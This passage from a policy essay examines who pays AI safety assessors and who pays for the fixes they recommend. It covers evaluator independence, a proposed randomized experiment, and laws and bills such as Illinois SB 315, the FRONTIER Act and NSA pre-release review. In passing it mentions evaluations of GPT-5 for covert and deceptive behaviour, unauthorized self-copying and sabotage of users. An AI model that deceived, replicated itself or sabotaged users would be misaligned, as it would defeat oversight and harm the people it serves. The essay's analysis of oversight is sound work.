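The dispute matters for evaluators even if OpenAI's account is true. An outside team that visits for six days depends on employees to explain the data and to mention what the team hasn't thought to ask for. If employees aren't sure what they may say, they will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn of a hazard or a possible remedy. Refusing fees doesn't protect METR from this. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to pull back from METR. The monitoring tests that METR announced two weeks later suggest that the relationship survived, though some of that work may predate the firings.

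### Why existing evaluations can't isolate the payer

No published study appears to compare AI evaluators' recommendations when different parties pay for the safety fixes. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps who funds the evaluators, which is a separate question from who pays for the fixes.

Existing evaluations are poor evidence on whether assessors' recommendations depend on who pays for the fixes. Apollo, which usually charges AI developers, and METR, which doesn't, both examined GPT-5. Their advice is hard to compare because Apollo looked for covert and deceptive behaviour, while METR looked at whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or sabotage its users. Even if they had run identical tests, the comparison would show only the effect of paying the evaluator, because OpenAI would have paid for the mitigations in both cases.

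Open-weight models allow a partial test of whether the payer influences recommendations, because businesses that build on these models pay for some of the safeguards. Researchers could check whether evaluators recommend more filtering and monitoring when those businesses will pay than when the AI developer will. But open-weight models are also harder to protect and can't be recalled, so evaluators have good reasons to give different advice about them whoever pays.

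### A direct test

An experiment could separate these effects, and AI is in some ways an easier subject for one than cladding or toxic waste. Researchers can make exact copies of a model and give each copy a known weakness, much as the economists in Austria broke the memory in identical computers. They can then apply each possible mitigation and measure what it achieves. The study could work as follows:

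1. Researchers take a small open-weight model and create six versions with different weaknesses, none of them dangerous outside the laboratory.
2. For each version they try out five mitigations. They measure how much harm each prevents, how much computing and staff time it needs, how long it delays release, how much it slows the model and how many legitimate requests it blocks.
3. Evaluators receive a file on each version with the test results, the five mitigations and their costs. A cover sheet says either that the AI developer will bear the costs or that an independent fund will reimburse it, including for lost business. Researchers assign the payer at random, so that each evaluator sees three files of each kind.
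4. A university hires all the evaluators and pays them the same fee, whatever they recommend.
5. The evaluators first rate how serious the weakness is. They then list privately every mitigation they think worth considering, and finally write a report for the AI developer.
6. A separate panel that doesn't know who will pay judges which mitigations each weakness requires.

The severity ratings would show whether the payer affects findings, and the reports would show whether it affects recommendations. If evaluators privately list an expensive mitigation but omit it from the report more often when the AI developer pays, that would be fairly direct evidence of anticipatory filtering. The panel's judgement would help show whether evaluators recommend too little when the developer pays or too much when the fund does.

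Researchers could test the effect of publication review at the same time. They would tell a random half of the evaluators that the AI developer must approve the report before anyone else sees it, and tell the others that the university will publish it unchanged. Each payer would appear equally often in both halves, so the researchers could estimate the effects of payer and publication review separately and see whether they reinforce each other.

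The main practical difficulty is finding enough evaluators. Suppose 40 people each judge six files, and about half of their reports recommend the most expensive mitigation. If the judgements are roughly independent, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 18 percentage points between payers. That is enough to detect an effect as large as the 24-point gap in unnecessary prescriptions in Beijing, but the study would easily miss a five-point gap. With 100 people, the detectable gap falls to about 11 points. The specialist organisations are small, so researchers would probably have to recruit academics and security testers too.

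Evaluators might also guess the purpose of the study and take care to ignore the payer. Varying other details on the cover sheet, such as the AI developer's size and the planned release date, could make this less likely. Showing each evaluator only one kind of payer would hide the purpose better but would require more evaluators.

The experiment would probably understate the pressure in real evaluations. METR and Apollo need an AI developer's permission to test its next model, but the participants in the experiment would not. If the payer still affected the recommendations, AI developers and evaluators would have good reason to worry about it. If not, researchers could repeat the study with a real AI developer that had agreed to carry out some of the recommendations, and with evaluators who hoped to work with it again.

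## Rules and proposals for paying AI assessors

The European Union and three American states already have rules that mention outside assessment of frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed more. The main designs differ in who chooses and pays the assessor, but in all of them the AI developer pays for the safety fixes.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice as one way to meet them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety commitments. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that drafters discussed dropping independent external evaluation but kept it in the final version.

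A company that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI must appoint outside evaluators to test its models, and would normally pay them. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions, one for a model that the company can show is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. Few organisations do this work, so the second exemption could matter a lot. A think tank called interface wanted to allow it only after a four-week search. The commitment covers evaluation, and evaluators can report findings without recommending anything, so a signatory may have no recommendations to answer.

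California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. The two laws' requirements on these points are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither law requires outside assessment, so a company that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply by disclosing that.

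New York's original RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, but legislators later removed the requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's expert working group recommended third-party audits, but the state's final law left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

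SB 315, which Illinois's governor signed on 6 July 2026, was the first American AI law to require a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, an AI developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must include any recommendations for complying better with the law. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, but it doesn't have to respond to the recommendations.

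The auditor mainly checks whether the AI developer follows its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds and applies mitigations, but the company chooses both. The auditor can recommend installing a filter that the company promised but didn't install, but has little basis for recommending one that the company never promised. Large online platforms in the EU similarly write the benchmarks that their auditors use.

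| Rule | Who selects the assessor | Who pays the assessor | Recommendations required? | Must the AI developer answer them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | AI developer | Normally the AI developer | No | No |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | AI developer, if it uses one | No rule | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | AI developer | AI developer | Where appropriate, on compliance | No |

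There is no equivalent federal requirement. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An executive order from June lets AI developers give the government early access to their models but doesn't require it.

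### Standards for independence

The Illinois bans on shared financial interests and result-based fees deal with the most obvious conflicts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe subtler ones in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. An assessor may rely on one company for regular work, employ people who still own shares in an AI company, or hope to work for a company it is evaluating. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose the conflicts of everyone involved, but it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client or make companies change auditors.

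Dependence on one client is a serious risk because there are few large AI developers. An auditor with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. Some outside assessors also do work that the developer's own staff would more naturally do. The Frontier Model Forum lists extra capacity during busy testing periods as one reason to hire outside assessors, and an assessor hired for that reason is more like a contractor than an auditor.

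AI assessors have no shared rule about donations either. AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI audits, has accepted money from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). METR refuses money from employees. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, argues that AVERI's donors want more accountability. That may be true, but readers need to know about the money to judge.

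Professional standards might help. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checks on AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discusses the case for turning this work into a profession. In September 2025 the British government published its own plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, recommend accreditation and clear guidelines for evaluators. Assessors would then have more to lose if they were found to have signed a lenient report.

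These standards are about the assessor's own finances and competence, so an assessor could satisfy them all and still practise anticipatory filtering.

### Licensed verifiers that AI developers hire

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether companies meet them. AI developers must pay for this oversight but can choose which licensed organisation provides it. Supporters think these organisations understand the technology better than a government agency and will improve their methods as they compete, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

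Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. California legislators rejected a similar idea, and Virginia is studying one.

The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require the largest AI developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend any corrective actions needed. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't review the final report first.

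The AI developer would have to give the verifier access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the verifier would have to disclose any limits on its work. This would give the developer, which pays for safety fixes, much less control over the assessment, but the developer would still choose and pay the verifier.

AI Frontiers objects that verifiers would compete for clients by being lenient. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the model, replies that every verifier would have to apply the same public standard and could lose its licence for poor work. Under the bill, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has verified prove inadequately protected. The verifier can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the AI developer failed to carry out.

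This rule deters anticipatory filtering more directly than most rules do, because a verifier that replaced an expensive fix with a cheap, inadequate one would lose its defence. But somebody would have to discover that the fix was inadequate, and a dangerous model could operate for years without causing a catastrophe. The government could order a second assessment to check the first, but unlike Gujarat's backchecks, it would be optional.

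The rule could also lead verifiers to recommend too much, since recommending more protects their licences and they don't pay for the work. The bill reduces this incentive a little by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Fear of annoying the client also gives them a reason to recommend less. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom supports mandatory checks for catastrophic risks but concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary checks more naturally. It leaves open whether there should be only one verifier, so that AI developers couldn't shop around.

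The bill's safety standard has a separate weakness. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $1 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would reduce that harm by $500 million. The model passes without the safeguard. The verifier only has to recommend what the model needs to meet the standard, so even a verifier with no bias towards its client could leave the safeguard out.

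The bill is also far from becoming law. In September it was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. Its provision on state law targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). In November Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not released the text by 26 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

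### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay assessors. AI developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set qualifications for assessors, approve evaluation methods and rotate assessors between companies. Assessors could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work.

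A central pool separates the party that commissions an assessment from the party that pays for the fixes more thoroughly than licensing does. An AI developer that disliked a report couldn't just hire another assessor. The results of the Gujarat experiment are somewhat encouraging, although it never tested a central pool on its own.

The main difficulty is deciding who sets the pool's priorities. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body, should bring the founders together and provide the first money. The companies could then favour topics unlikely to lead to expensive fixes. For example, the fund might pay for many tests of whether models refuse dangerous questions but few studies of whether a release should be delayed. Even if every assessor were independent, the questions that could cost the companies most might never be examined.

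Independent management and the contribution formula each partly address this problem. If contributions were compulsory, a company couldn't reduce its payment after a bad report. But Koivula and Tlaie present the fund as something companies would set up together. If the largest contributor provided $50 million of a $150 million budget, it could remove a third of the money by leaving, and managers might worry about that when choosing what to study.

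A fund could protect itself by letting people outside the industry choose the topics and by publishing proposals it turned down. As the proposal for the fund notes, it would still need AI developers to give assessors access to unreleased models, but a voluntary fund has no obvious way to force a company to do so.

### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers favors requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that recommends too few safety fixes may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to give good advice. A developer could look for a lenient insurer, just as it could for a lenient verifier, but the insurer would be risking its own capital.

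The insurer would choose and pay any assessor it used, while the AI developer would pay for the safeguards and, through its premiums, the insurance. The insurer might therefore ask for too much safety work, since it benefits from safeguards that the developer buys. Competition would limit this if another insurer offered the same cover with fewer demands.

Insurers may not be able to price a catastrophe that has never happened. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. CSIS is discussing businesses that use AI, but AI developers would be even harder to insure because there are very few past losses to learn from.

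Giving insurers more access could solve part of this. CSIS expects the market's other problems to become easier to fix once insurers can see what they are covering. A compulsory insurance law could give them the same access that the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers. Koivula and Tlaie also want clear liability laws, because an insurer has little reason to prevent harm that its customer wouldn't have to pay for.

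A limit on the insurer's losses could weaken its advice even if it priced the risk perfectly. Suppose a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the safeguard saves the insurer only $1 million a year. If the safeguard causes a delay that costs the AI developer $50 million, a $1 million premium discount won't persuade the developer to wait. The insurer could refuse to cover the developer without the safeguard, but a competitor with the same limited exposure might accept. A higher limit would improve the incentive if insurers had enough capital to offer it.

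### Government assessors paid from taxes

A government institute doesn't need to please AI developers to earn fees. It can also handle classified information, which matters for advice on weapons and cyberattacks. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

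The American AI Security Act, which he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to test certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The AI developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The developer would therefore pay for the fixes without commissioning or controlling the tests, and its duty to respond would be much stronger than a duty to publish an explanation.

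But governments also have budgets and political interests. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hold back the AI industry, and an agency under his authority might hesitate to recommend a costly delay. Another administration might want to look tough after an accident and demand too much. Budget cuts could weaken the reviews without any change to the law, because the bill lets a company release its model if the government misses the deadline.

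Congress could guard against both problems by funding an institute for several years at a time and requiring it to publish its advice where security allowed. Thurnherr and colleagues also describe arrangements in which governments develop evaluations with contractors or give grants to outside organisations, so an agency wouldn't need to employ every expert itself. These measures would make it harder for officials to suppress a recommendation or for a budget cut to stop one, though they wouldn't remove political influence.

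| Design | Who selects the assessor | Who pays the assessor | Who controls the study | Who pays for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | AI developer | AI developer | Mostly the verifier, under government rules | AI developer |
| Pooled fund | The fund | AI developers jointly | The fund and assessor, if companies cooperate | AI developer |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, which the AI developer chooses | Insurer, using premiums | Insurer, if it has access | AI developer |
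| Government review | Government | Taxpayers | Government | AI developer |

### A month's delay under two bills

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. An assessor finds that the model could help criminals carry out serious cyberattacks. Engineers are working on a filter that would block requests for such help, but it won't be ready until 1 April. The assessor thinks the company should wait, which would cost it $50 million in lost sales.

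If the FRONTIER Act were already in force, a licensed verifier might recommend the delay in a report on 1 February. The Commerce Department and the AI developer would receive the report at the same time, and the developer would have until 15 February to say what it would do about the recommendation. On that last day, the developer might answer that it will release the model on time and add the filter later.

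The verifier would have until 22 February to give the company its opinion, which might well be that the plan is inadequate. The company wouldn't have to send that opinion to the government until 3 March, two days after the release. Officials would have known about the original recommendation for a month, but the Commerce Secretary could order a delay only after finding that the risk was imminent. Without such an order, the bill wouldn't penalise the company for going ahead. A verifier that thought the risk was imminent would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours.

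The public would see a summary and a redacted report, but the bill doesn't require the company to publish its answer or the verifier's final opinion. The company could also choose another verifier next time. The verifier would still have a good reason to recommend the delay, because it could lose its licence if it suggested only closer monitoring after release and that proved inadequate. Fathom wants the bill to give the government more power to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent, which would help in this situation.

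Under the American AI Security Act, the company might give the NSA access on 30 January. If the agency recommended the filter by 1 March, the company would generally have to wait until April and accept the $50 million loss. If the NSA used its full extension, it would finish on 31 March, and the filter would be ready the next day. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could release the model without the filter.

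The company could no longer easily refuse, so it would have more reason to lobby officials before they made their recommendation. The NSA wouldn't lose a client by recommending the delay, but its officials might expect the White House to object. They could then approve the release on 1 March without recommending the extra month in writing.
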